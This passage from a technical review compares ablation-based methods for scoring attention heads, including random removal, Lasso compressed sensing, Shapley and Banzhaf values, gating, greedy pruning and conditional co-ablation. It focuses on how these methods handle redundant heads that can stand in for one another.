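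Yang and colleagues ranked the heads on a task with ten kinds of action, then removed the top or bottom quarter and tested the models on that task and others. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The "objects" task asks for one of nine activities involving musical instruments.

| Model | Actions, top quarter removed | Objects, top quarter removed | Objects, bottom quarter removed | Correlation between rankings for the two tasks |
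|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | +0.8 | 0.61 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −5.2 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | 0.0 | 0.17 |

Removing the bottom quarter of heads raised accuracy on the action task by 3.9 to 12.9 points. Part of this gain may be chance, because Yang and colleagues appear to have used the same test videos to rank the heads and to measure accuracy. The other tasks are a fairer test, and they support the ranking. The top quarter of a separate ranking for the object task shared 34 to 57 heads with the top quarter for actions, compared with 24 expected by chance. VideoMAE V2 had the least overlap, perhaps because its two tasks depend on different heads or because 3,000 runs are too few to produce a stable ranking.

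Yang and colleagues didn't compare random removal with single removal, so their results don't show that random removal ranks heads better. They do show that a head's score depends on the rest of the model. When they switched off the MLP in a V-JEPA layer and ranked that layer's heads again, some heads' ranks changed a lot. In another test, they kept only the lower-ranked half of V-JEPA's heads and retrained only the MLPs, using the model's original training objective and no labels for actions or objects. Accuracy partly recovered on both tasks, so at least some of the lower-ranked heads carried useful information that the original MLPs didn't fully use.

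### Compressed sensing in language models

Bair and colleagues remove heads at random for a different reason, mainly to avoid testing every head separately, which takes 1,024 evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B. They borrow a technique from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a few combined measurements when most of its entries are zero. Here, the signal is the list of changes in accuracy from removing each head.

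They remove random sets of heads by setting their outputs to zero, measure accuracy on a task each time, and fit the results with a regression called Lasso. It chooses the values x that minimise

(1/2M) Σₘ (yₘ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φₘⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

M is the number of evaluations, yₘ is the accuracy in evaluation m, and Φₘⱼ is 1 if that evaluation removes head j and 0 otherwise. β₀ is the estimated accuracy with all heads present, and xⱼ is the estimated change from removing head j. The last term penalises large values of x and sets many of them to exactly zero. Bair and colleagues pick the heads with the most negative xⱼ.

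The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task, and additivity, meaning that the effect of removing several heads is close to the sum of their separate effects. If both hold, theory suggests that the number of evaluations needed grows only in proportion to k log(N/k), where N is the total number of heads and k is the number that matter. For five heads out of 1,024, k log(N/k) is about 27, which must be multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

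The version that worked best balanced the sets so that each head was missing about equally often. The experiments covered six Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by an average of 40.6 percentage points, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Removing the top five lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the top five lowered GSM8K accuracy by 60.5 points. Replacing the Llama heads' outputs with their average outputs, instead of zeros, still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points, so the use of zeros didn't cause most of the damage.

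They also compared the method with two searches that remove one head at a time. The first removes every head in turn and picks the five that do the most damage. The second picks only the most damaging head, keeps it removed, tests all the others again, and continues until it has five. The table gives the loss in performance on Llama 3.1 8B after removing the five heads from each search:

| Search | Evaluations | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
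|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, tested once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| One head at a time, retested after each choice | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Random removal with balanced sets | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Random removal needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than the slower search. However, the maths result in the table was better than usual. The average over three random seeds was 40.6 points, which rose to 52.4 with 300 evaluations.

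The saving also doesn't count the evaluations needed to find good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations at masking rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, then keeping the combination whose top-ranked heads do the most damage when removed. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than testing each head once but about a third of what the slower search requires. The saving is larger if the settings carry over to a new task without another search.

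This method does little to correct for redundancy. The maths experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used 100 evaluations and a masking rate of 2%, so each head was removed in about two evaluations, and any given pair was removed together in an expected 0.04. Most interchangeable pairs were therefore never removed together. Even if they had been, Lasso couldn't have represented the interaction, because the regression has no term for it and treats it as noise.

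The method works best for heads with large effects of their own. Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for about 35 points of the loss on GSM8K, and earlier research had identified both as important for arithmetic. One attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The ranking of the other heads is less stable. With 100 evaluations, on average only a third of the method's top five heads matched the top five from single removal, rising to 53% with 300 evaluations. Bair and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the small effects of the remaining heads.

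On all four tasks, the slower search did more damage than testing each head once. Interactions between heads could explain this, because the search can find heads that become important only after others are removed. It also remeasures the remaining heads at every step, so it has more chances to correct for noise.

Bair and colleagues argue that they don't need to estimate interactions for their purpose. They compared their method with ProxySPEX, which does estimate them. With 500 evaluations, ProxySPEX found five heads whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. Their method achieved a drop of 41.1 points with 300 evaluations, and it searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only the 96 heads in three layers. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what ProxySPEX could find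 with that many.

### When the model is too damaged to measure

A higher masking rate exposes more redundancy, but it can also stop the model from working. Bair and colleagues found a few heads that almost every task depends on, which they call universal heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either head 1.29 or head 1.31 alone lowers accuracy on maths by about 81 points. At a masking rate of 2%, about 4% of runs lack at least one of these two heads. At 25% the share is 44%, and at 50% it is 75%.

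If performance is zero whenever either universal head is missing, every other head's difference is multiplied by (1 − p)², the probability that both are present. At 50% removal, A's difference falls from 5 to 1.25 and C's from 4 to 1. Their order stays the same, but the differences are harder to detect because they are smaller and the universal heads make performance vary greatly from run to run. Exempting the universal heads from random removal would allow a higher removal rate for the others. Bair and colleagues instead remove them from the final list of task-specific heads, which partly explains why the remaining heads have so little effect on general benchmarks.

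A damaged model can also behave in ways that neither the intact model nor the empty one does. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two copies of Qwen3-4B communicate. The first copy processes a question and passes on its cache, the stored keys and values that attention uses. The second copy uses this cache when it generates an answer. The cache has 288 groups of keys and values, each used by four heads.

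To rank the groups, they applied Bair and colleagues' method to the first copy's 1,152 heads, with 200 evaluations and a masking rate of about 5%, and added up the four heads' scores in each group. They then kept only some of the groups and set the rest to zero. When the second copy could also see the question, it had these accuracies on GSM8K:

| Groups kept | Highest-ranked groups | Random groups |
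|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 60.5% |
| All 288 | 91.7% | 91.7% |

With random groups, keeping 50 was much worse than keeping 10, even though it preserved more of the cache. Presumably the second copy could answer from the question alone when almost all of the cache was zero, but a larger random part of the cache led it to wrong answers. A ranking based on many such states could rank units highly for preventing a failure that never occurs in the intact model. The experiment tests the head ranking only indirectly, because it scores heads by zeroing their outputs but then removes keys and values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also caution that 200 measurements are few for 1,152 coefficients, and that many of the lower-ranked coefficients are at or near zero.

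*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* accepts that ablations push activations away from their normal range and aims to predict how the output changes under this shift. That is reasonable for predicting the effect of future ablations of the same kind, but less satisfactory for explaining what a head contributes when every other head is working normally, especially at higher masking rates.

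### Short-range heads

A ranking by random removal can still miss sets of heads that are important as a group. Yang and colleagues found such a set in V-JEPA by ranking heads by spatial range, the attention-weighted average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. Removing the 96 heads with the shortest range lowered accuracy on the action task by 43.6 points, while removing the 96 heads that scored highest under random removal lowered it by 34.3.

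The task had 280 test videos, so the gap is about 26 videos. The gap is more convincing because the high-scoring heads were apparently ranked on the same videos, which gave them an advantage. Removing the short-range heads also did more damage in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about the same amount in the original VideoMAE.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to short steps combining across layers. They kept either the half of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest range or the half with the longest, changed the central token slightly, and measured how strongly distant tokens responded. The response was stronger with the long-range heads in early layers, but stronger with the short-range heads in later layers, because many short steps had carried the change across the image.

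This explains why the short-range heads matter, but not fully why their individual scores understate their joint effect. If every step in a chain depended on one particular head, removing any of those heads would break the chain, so each would score high. The understatement makes more sense if several heads can perform each step. If any one of four heads can perform a function that contributes 10 points, each would score only 0.16 at a masking rate of 25%. All four would rank below a head that alone performs a function contributing half a point, even though removing all four would lose the full 10 points.

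Another experiment by Yang and colleagues makes this kind of redundancy plausible. They replaced the removed heads' attention weights with fixed weights that depend only on the relative positions of two tokens, so the heads could still average information from the current video but could no longer adjust their attention to its content. This recovered 56% of the accuracy lost by removing the short-range heads, and 27% of the accuracy lost by removing the highest-scoring heads. Much of what the short-range heads do is therefore simple averaging over nearby tokens, which many heads could do.

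## How can credit be divided among heads that can replace one another?

Removing heads at random gives A and B some credit, but the amount depends on the masking rate. The Shapley value avoids this choice by giving every subset of heads a fixed weight. For n units, unit i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other units. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the units in S come on before i when all the units come on in a random order.

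In the four-head model, A adds 10 points if it is turned on before B and nothing if it is turned on after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A and B each get a share of 5. C always adds 4 and D never adds anything. The shares of 5, 5, 4 and 0 add up to the intact model's 14 points.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has all four of the following properties:

- The shares add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅).
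- Two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get equal shares.
- A unit that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If performance is the sum of two scores, a unit's share is the sum of its shares in each.

These properties determine how credit is divided in the example without averaging over orders. The fourth lets us treat A and B's job separately from C's. The second splits the 10 points equally between A and B, and the third leaves all 4 points of the other job to C.

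### Large groups get small shares

If m heads can all do the same 10-point job, only the first one turned on adds the 10 points. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 10/m. The interaction terms I(T) defined earlier give the same result. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the units in T, and for m interchangeable heads the only nonzero term is the one for the whole group.

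With three interchangeable heads, each gets 3.3 points and ranks below C, which gets 4. An engineer who pruned from the bottom would remove D, then all three heads, and lose 10 points before removing C. The ranking can mislead even when there are only two interchangeable heads. An engineer who used the Shapley ranking to keep two of the original four heads would choose A and B, which score 10 together, whereas B and C would score 14. Dividing credit equally is a reasonable way to explain where the performance comes from, but it doesn't show which heads to prune first.

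Like integrated gradients, the Shapley value doesn't distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate. If all m heads are needed for a 10-point gain, only the last head switched on raises the score. Averaged over all orderings, each head gets 10/m, the same as when any one head is enough.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every subset equal weight instead:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)].

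This is the difference dᵢ that random removal measures at a masking rate of 50%, so each of m interchangeable heads gets 10/2^(m−1):

| Interchangeable heads | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The two rules differ because most subsets of a large set contain about half its members. For one of BERT's 144 heads, about 95% of the subsets contain between 60 and 83 of the other 143, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures the head's effect in a model that has lost about half its heads. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, including the sizes at which nearly all of a head's substitutes are missing. It therefore leaves large groups of interchangeable heads with more credit.

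### Estimating Shapley values for 144 heads

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual model, to find heads that help in one language but interfere in others. They fine-tuned the model on English data only. The two tasks were XNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another and covers 15 languages, and labelling words with their parts of speech. They measured performance as accuracy on 512 examples.

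The starting point is Monte Carlo sampling. The researcher draws a random order, removes the heads one by one in that order and records how much accuracy changes at each step. A head's estimate is its average over many orders. Held and Yang made two changes to reduce the computation:

1. **Truncation.** They abandon an order once fewer than half of the heads remain, and start a new one.
2. **Early stopping.** They stop sampling a head once they are confident that its value is positive. This treats the heads like the arms of a slot machine in a bandit problem, where a player spends more trials on the arms that are still uncertain.

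To decide when to stop, they use a bound on the gap between a head's average so far and its true value,

σ√(2 log(3/δ)/t) + 3R log(3/δ)/t,

where t is the number of samples, σ is their standard deviation, R is the range of possible values and δ is the accepted risk of error. They set R to 1 and δ to 0.1, which makes the second term about 10.2/t. By this formula, confirming that a head is worth one percentage point of accuracy takes more than 1,000 samples even if they never vary. The whole calculation took several days on one graphics processor and about a hundred times as much computation as the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

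Early stopping works better for finding harmful heads than for ranking all heads, because a very useful head passes the test early and its estimate stays rough.

### What truncation does to redundant heads

Suppose A, B, C and D are four of the 144 heads. Removing A lowers performance only if B has already been removed. Truncation discards the later removals, when B is most likely to be missing, so B was removed before A in only about a quarter of the remaining cases, instead of half without truncation. A's average falls from 5 to about 2.5, while C's stays at 4, so C now ranks above A.

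For m interchangeable heads, truncation divides the share of 10/m by a further 2^(m−1). Three heads that can each do the 10-point job get about 0.8 each. It has the opposite effect on two heads that are both needed, raising each from 5 to about 7.5. In terms of random removal, truncation averages over masking rates from 0 to 50% and leaves out the rest. (Counting each discarded removal as a zero would halve all of these figures but leave their order unchanged.)

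Held and Yang chose this bias because they wanted to measure what heads do when most of the network is present. That makes sense for light pruning, but the resulting scores no longer add up to the whole gain, and they give redundant heads less credit than the true Shapley value would.

### Results on pruning

In step-by-step pruning of XLM-R on XNLI, the truncated ranking beat random removal by 5.8 percentage points, plain Monte Carlo estimates by 1.6 and the gradient score by 0.6, averaged over all pruning levels. The gaps were widest with 44% of the heads left, at 20.9, 15.1 and 12.2 points respectively. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, the gradient score did better, though by then neither ranking left a model that performed well above chance.

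Judging by these averages, plain Monte Carlo did about a point worse than the gradient score, so the Shapley value's theoretical properties alone didn't give it an advantage. Plain sampling may have been too noisy, or the truncated target may suit pruning better, since an engineer usually wants to keep a working model.

The clearest benefit of Shapley values is that they are negative for harmful heads. The gradient score takes an absolute value, so it can't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Removing the four to nine heads with reliably negative Shapley values raised XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.59 points over the 15 languages, compared with about 0.4 points when using the gradient score to choose the same number of heads. One head in layer 6 was harmful in 14 languages and helpful only in Swahili.

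In Chinese part-of-speech labelling, removing 18 selected heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so identifying the right heads accounts for only part of the gain.

### Later uses of Shapley values

Fekete and Bjerva used the same procedure to study grammar in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, then calculated every head's value for each of 67 constructions. This gave each construction a profile of 144 numbers, one per head, and they grouped similar profiles into ten clusters. Related constructions often landed in the same cluster. For example, one cluster consisted mainly of sentences with words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context.

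Dividing credit is useful here because two constructions that rely on the same interchangeable heads will have similar profiles. Removing one head at a time could leave those heads out of both profiles. But the procedure uses truncation, so it still gives large redundant groups little weight.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, saves computation by ignoring interactions among three or more heads. This can make the credit badly wrong when heads are redundant. Measured from a model with no heads, three interchangeable heads have terms of 10 for each head, −10 for each pair and 10 for the triple. Leaving out the triple's term gives each head a credit of 10 − ½(10 + 10) = 0 instead of 3.3.

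Bouchaffra's scores also measure how varied the heads' attention is, rather than how well the model performs. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of the tokens they attend to most. The paper gives the pair term the opposite sign from the general formula it states, so a head scores higher when it shares information with another. Two heads that always make the same choices, with entropy H, should get H/2 each but instead get 1.5H each. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity on maths problems from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. The scores therefore carry some information about which heads can be removed with less harm, but this result isn't evidence for dividing credit equally.

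Two other papers, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), train separate classifiers to predict whether a language model's answer is right, then use Shapley-type values to divide the classifier's prediction among the heads. A high value means that a head is a good indicator of correctness, but the language model itself may not rely on that head. This is presumably why the first paper then sets the selected heads to zero and checks whether the output changes.

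### Learned gates select a set

Other methods look for a set of heads that is sufficient, without trying to divide the credit. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues put a learned gate on each head of a translation model and minimised

translation loss + λ × (expected number of open gates).

A count of open gates has no useful gradient, so each gate is random during training. Its value is drawn from a Hard Concrete distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives a substantial probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. Training can adjust these probabilities smoothly, and in practice almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. A larger λ closes more gates.

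They first pruned only the encoder, which had 48 heads. Keeping 10 heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on news and other formal text, and keeping 4 was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles. They also put gates on all 144 of the formal-text model's heads. With 58 heads left, it scored 29.36 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A new model trained from the start with the same 58 heads scored 28.95, so the extra heads had apparently helped during training.

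The encoder's weights kept training while its gates closed, and some functions moved to other heads. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations. The number of surviving heads therefore shows how few a retrained encoder needs, but these may not be the heads that performed those functions originally.

A sparsity penalty also forces a choice between interchangeable heads. In the four-head model with a penalty of 1 point per head, keeping all four scores 14 − 4 = 10. The two best sets, A with C and B with C, each score 12.

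Gates that can be partly open also end up keeping one head and removing the other. With the same penalty on gate size, the derivative for A's gate is 10(1 − b) − 1, which is positive only when b is below 0.9. The gates balance when both are at 0.9, but this balance is unstable. If A's gate rises slightly above 0.9, B's gate starts to close, which makes A's gate open further, until A's gate is at 1 and B's is at 0. A small random difference at the start can reverse the result, so two runs can rank A and B in opposite orders.

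### Repeating the selection

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use this instability to look for redundancy. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the gates, so functions can't move between heads. After a first fit without a penalty, they train the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. This gives each head one of three roles:

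- A facilitating head stays open under both pressures.
- An interfering head stays closed under both.
- An irrelevant head follows the pressure.

In one run on the four-head model, A might be facilitating and B irrelevant, and in the next run the roles might be reversed. C would always be facilitating and D always irrelevant. Over many runs, only C would have a high minimum facilitation score, while A, B and C would all have high maximum scores. A head with a low minimum and a high maximum, such as A or B, may therefore be redundant.

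Nam and colleagues did ten runs on each of three tasks with four Llama 3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Task | Heads facilitating in every run | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap. Redundancy is a natural explanation for the gap between the columns, but errors in the fits could produce some of it. If each run had a 10% chance of wrongly classing an irrelevant head as facilitating, the head would have a 65% chance of appearing in the last column after ten runs. Closing the heads from several runs together would be a stronger test, because closing genuine substitutes together should do more damage than closing them separately.

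Some independent evidence supports using the highest score. Earlier studies had used activation patching to link certain heads to particular tasks. Nam and colleagues found that these heads had significantly higher maximum scores over 10 or 20 runs than other heads did.

A variant of the method trains the gates to preserve one task and destroy another. Destroying a task requires closing every head that could do it, so this objective would close both A and B. Nam and colleagues applied it to tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals, which a prompt can present through examples or through an instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When plurals were the test task, gates trained to destroy the use of instructions lowered accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 0, but on example prompts only from 98% to 92%. Gates trained to destroy the use of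 examples lowered accuracy on example prompts to 0, but also lowered accuracy on instruction prompts to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem to use partly separate heads, and the degree of separation varies between tasks.

### Greedy removal with rescoring

Rescoring the heads after each removal also avoids discarding both A and B. With the gate-gradient score, removing A raises B's score from 0 to 10, so D goes next, then C and finally B. Performance stays at 14 until only B and C remain, which is better than with the Shapley ranking.

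However, the order of removal is a poor measure of importance. In this example, it ranks A below D, and it would have ranked B below D if B had been removed first.

Guo and Sheridan's version, Greedy-Gnorm, multiplies the sizes of the gradients of the model's output with respect to a head's query, key and value matrices, and removes the head with the smallest product. Each removal requires new backward passes, so ranking all of BERT's heads takes 144 rounds instead of one. After removing a head from BERT, they found that gradients had changed in other layers too. This supports rescoring the heads after each removal, although their comparisons didn't isolate the benefit of doing so.

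Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) report in *Entropy Meets Importance* that BERT's accuracy fell sharply once pruning by a fixed gradient score, without rescoring, passed a certain level. They prove that keeping the k highest-scoring heads minimises the sum of the removed heads' scores, but that sum isn't the true loss when heads are interchangeable, as A and B are. Their solution adds a term that favours heads with concentrated attention. It improved the results, but it doesn't test whether one head can replace another.

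Greedy pruning can find almost all of the spare heads in a simple enough model. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a theoretical model with H heads and F hidden features to detect. Greedy pruning removed about H − F heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one per feature.

### Minimal sets and ties

Researchers often call the result of such a search a minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four definitions of this term, using an example that adds three units to the XOR circuit described earlier. The six units output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is XOR. A set of units is correct if the XOR of their outputs is always x₂.

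| Definition | Requirement for a correct set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit breaks it | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct set has fewer units | Unit 1 |

None of these definitions guarantees a unique answer. In the four-head model, {A, C} and {B, C} both preserve the full 14 points and satisfy all four definitions. A minimal circuit that contains B but not A is therefore not evidence that A is unimportant.

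The circuit's size can also depend on the search order. Suppose one head can do a job alone, and two other heads can do it together. A greedy search that tests the single head first removes it and then has to keep the other two. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal, since neither remaining head can be removed, but it isn't cardinally minimal.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding units to a correct circuit never breaks it. Interfering heads violate this condition. To guarantee the condition holds, the paper uses a much stricter test of correctness, which requires the circuit to match the model throughout a continuous range of inputs and replacement values.

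Under the same condition, the paper proves that every correct circuit contains at least one unit from each blocking set, which is a group of units whose removal leaves no correct circuit. The smallest sets that meet this requirement are the cardinally minimal circuits. In the four-head model, the minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, so the cardinally minimal circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}. The blocking sets show that A and B can replace each other, which neither circuit shows by itself.

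Finding them takes a lot of computation because the number of groups to test grows quickly. Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three in their experiments, which used small vision networks with neurons or convolutional filters as units. A search with that limit would miss any job that four heads can each do.

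## How can units that matter only after others fail be found?

Testing every group of heads for redundancy takes too many runs, but the search is much shorter if a researcher knows one member of the group. Removing that head should make its substitutes important. In the four-head model, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 10 points, while C's effect stays at 4 and D's at 0. Gong and colleagues developed this idea into a method called conditional co-ablation.

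### Removing a known set first

The researcher starts with a primary set S, the heads already known to do the job. For every other head u, the method has three steps:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record how the logits change when u goes.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. The heads with the largest growth rank highest.

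This doesn't rank heads by general importance. C scores 0 because its effect is the same with or without A.

To measure the size of a change, let vᵢ be the change in token i's logit and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives that token. The size is

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ.

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. Likely tokens count most, and adding the same number to every logit counts as no change because it doesn't affect the probabilities. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

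The change in u's effect equals the sum of all interactions I(T), defined earlier, between u and one or more heads in S. In the second step, u's effect is the joint damage from removing S and u, minus the damage from removing S alone. Both quantities are sums of interaction terms, and the terms without u cancel. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model then leaves only the interactions between u and heads in S. For B, with A as the primary set, the only such term is I(A,B) = 10. The method measures the sum without testing each subset of S.

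If a third head, F, could also do what A does, removing A alone would leave B's effect at 0. B's effect would grow only if the primary set contained both A and F.

Conditional co-ablation can also distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the earlier comparison, both had an interaction of 7 points with A. But removing A raises the size of the backup's effect from 0 to 7 points, which gives it a positive score, and lowers the size of the counterweight's effect from 7 to 0, which gives it a negative score.

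Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 1 forward evaluations, not counting one of the intact model, and no backward passes. GPT-2 small with three primary heads has 141 candidates, so scoring them takes 283 evaluations. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the method took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Recovering the known backups

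Gong and colleagues used the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small as the primary set and tested whether the method ranked the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC (called AUROC in the Geneformer study), where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
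| Activity correlated with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Size of the removal effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Change between the two states | 0.941 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Change between the two states | 0.938 |
| Direct effect on the logit difference | Change between the two states | 0.971 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states, since AtP* does almost as well as actual removal once it makes the same comparison. The best result of 0.665 is only the best among scores that attribute the output to individual heads of the intact model. Two other intact-state measures do better, but they rely on knowing either which heads are the name movers or what a name mover attends to.

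The change in direct effect gives the best result, but it requires knowing the two competing names. It also closely resembles the measurement Wang and colleagues used to identify the backups, so it should score well. Its top eight heads repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, probably because that head's contribution also rises when it has less to suppress.

When there are few backups to find, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC despite mistakes near the top. The top eight heads from conditional co-ablation included four of the documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. One reason may be that E squares the effects. A head whose effect grows from 10 to 11 gains 21, while a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 4 gains 16. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Gong and colleagues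 kept subtraction as the default, partly because division is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model.

The documented labels came from an experiment that removed the name movers, so they may favour a method that also removes them. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second list, without removing anything, of five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and single removal scored 0.444.

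They also tested whether removing any three influential heads would expose the backups. From 5,000 random triples, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. When these triples served as the primary sets, the average ROC-AUC was only 0.40. The original result therefore depended on removing the name movers in particular, not just on disturbing the model by a similar amount.

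### Replacing the missing part of the circuit

A circuit that leaves out the backups should respond more strongly than the full model to losing its name movers. Gong and colleagues measure each response as the change in logit difference, and define incompleteness as the absolute difference between the two responses. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

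This is weaker evidence than it seems. The documented circuit, with all its backups, had an incompleteness of 0.30. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting their earlier effects, lowered this to 0.18, though that set contained only one documented backup. A set can therefore produce the right overall response without containing the right heads.

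In a second test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each method's top eight heads and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average gap between the two logit differences was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects and 1.24 for random heads. They describe 0.99 as a close match, but removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

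### Other behaviours and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests. In one, they removed a primary set, froze each remaining head at the output it had in the intact model, and measured how much further performance fell. A larger fall means the head had been compensating more. Across four types of primary head and three forms of prompt for each, the growth score correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

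The other test covered eight models from six families. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads in each model, and each scoring method selected ten more heads to remove. The table shows the ratio of the total damage to the damage from removing the same primary set and ten random heads, averaged by model family. The second column leaves out Qwen2.5 7B, which had by far the largest ratio for conditional co-ablation.

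| Method | All families | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| AtP* on the intact model | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Single removal | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Next-strongest induction heads | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random selection on all eight models, but it had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. With Qwen excluded, even the heads chosen by single removal did more damage on average than those chosen by conditional co-ablation. Heads that were important all along can also score well on this test, not just those that became important after the primary set was removed. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method finds backups in these models.

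### Choosing the primary set

The main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. This set can be incomplete if the backups respond gradually. In GPT-2 small, removing one of the three name movers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads did more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Removing heads one at a time can't identify the primary heads if it also gives them scores near 0. Treating each head in turn as the only primary head would require testing every pair, and could still miss a group of three. Ranking heads by direct effect is more practical, but would miss primary heads that act through other heads.

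### Estimating interactions without a primary set

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates interactions between units by removing many random subsets of them and training gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's performance from the list of missing units. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees whose predictions are added together. The method then converts the trained trees into one coefficient for each influential unit or group.

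For the four-head model, let each x be +1 if that head is missing and −1 if it is present. Performance becomes

v = 9.5 − 2.5x_A − 2.5x_B − 2.5x_A·x_B − 2x_C.

The coefficient of x_A·x_B measures how A and B interact. It is −2.5 because either head alone can do the job. If the job required both, it would be +2.5, while the coefficients for A and B alone would stay the same. The sign of the x_A·x_B coefficient therefore distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate, which the Shapley and Banzhaf values can't do.

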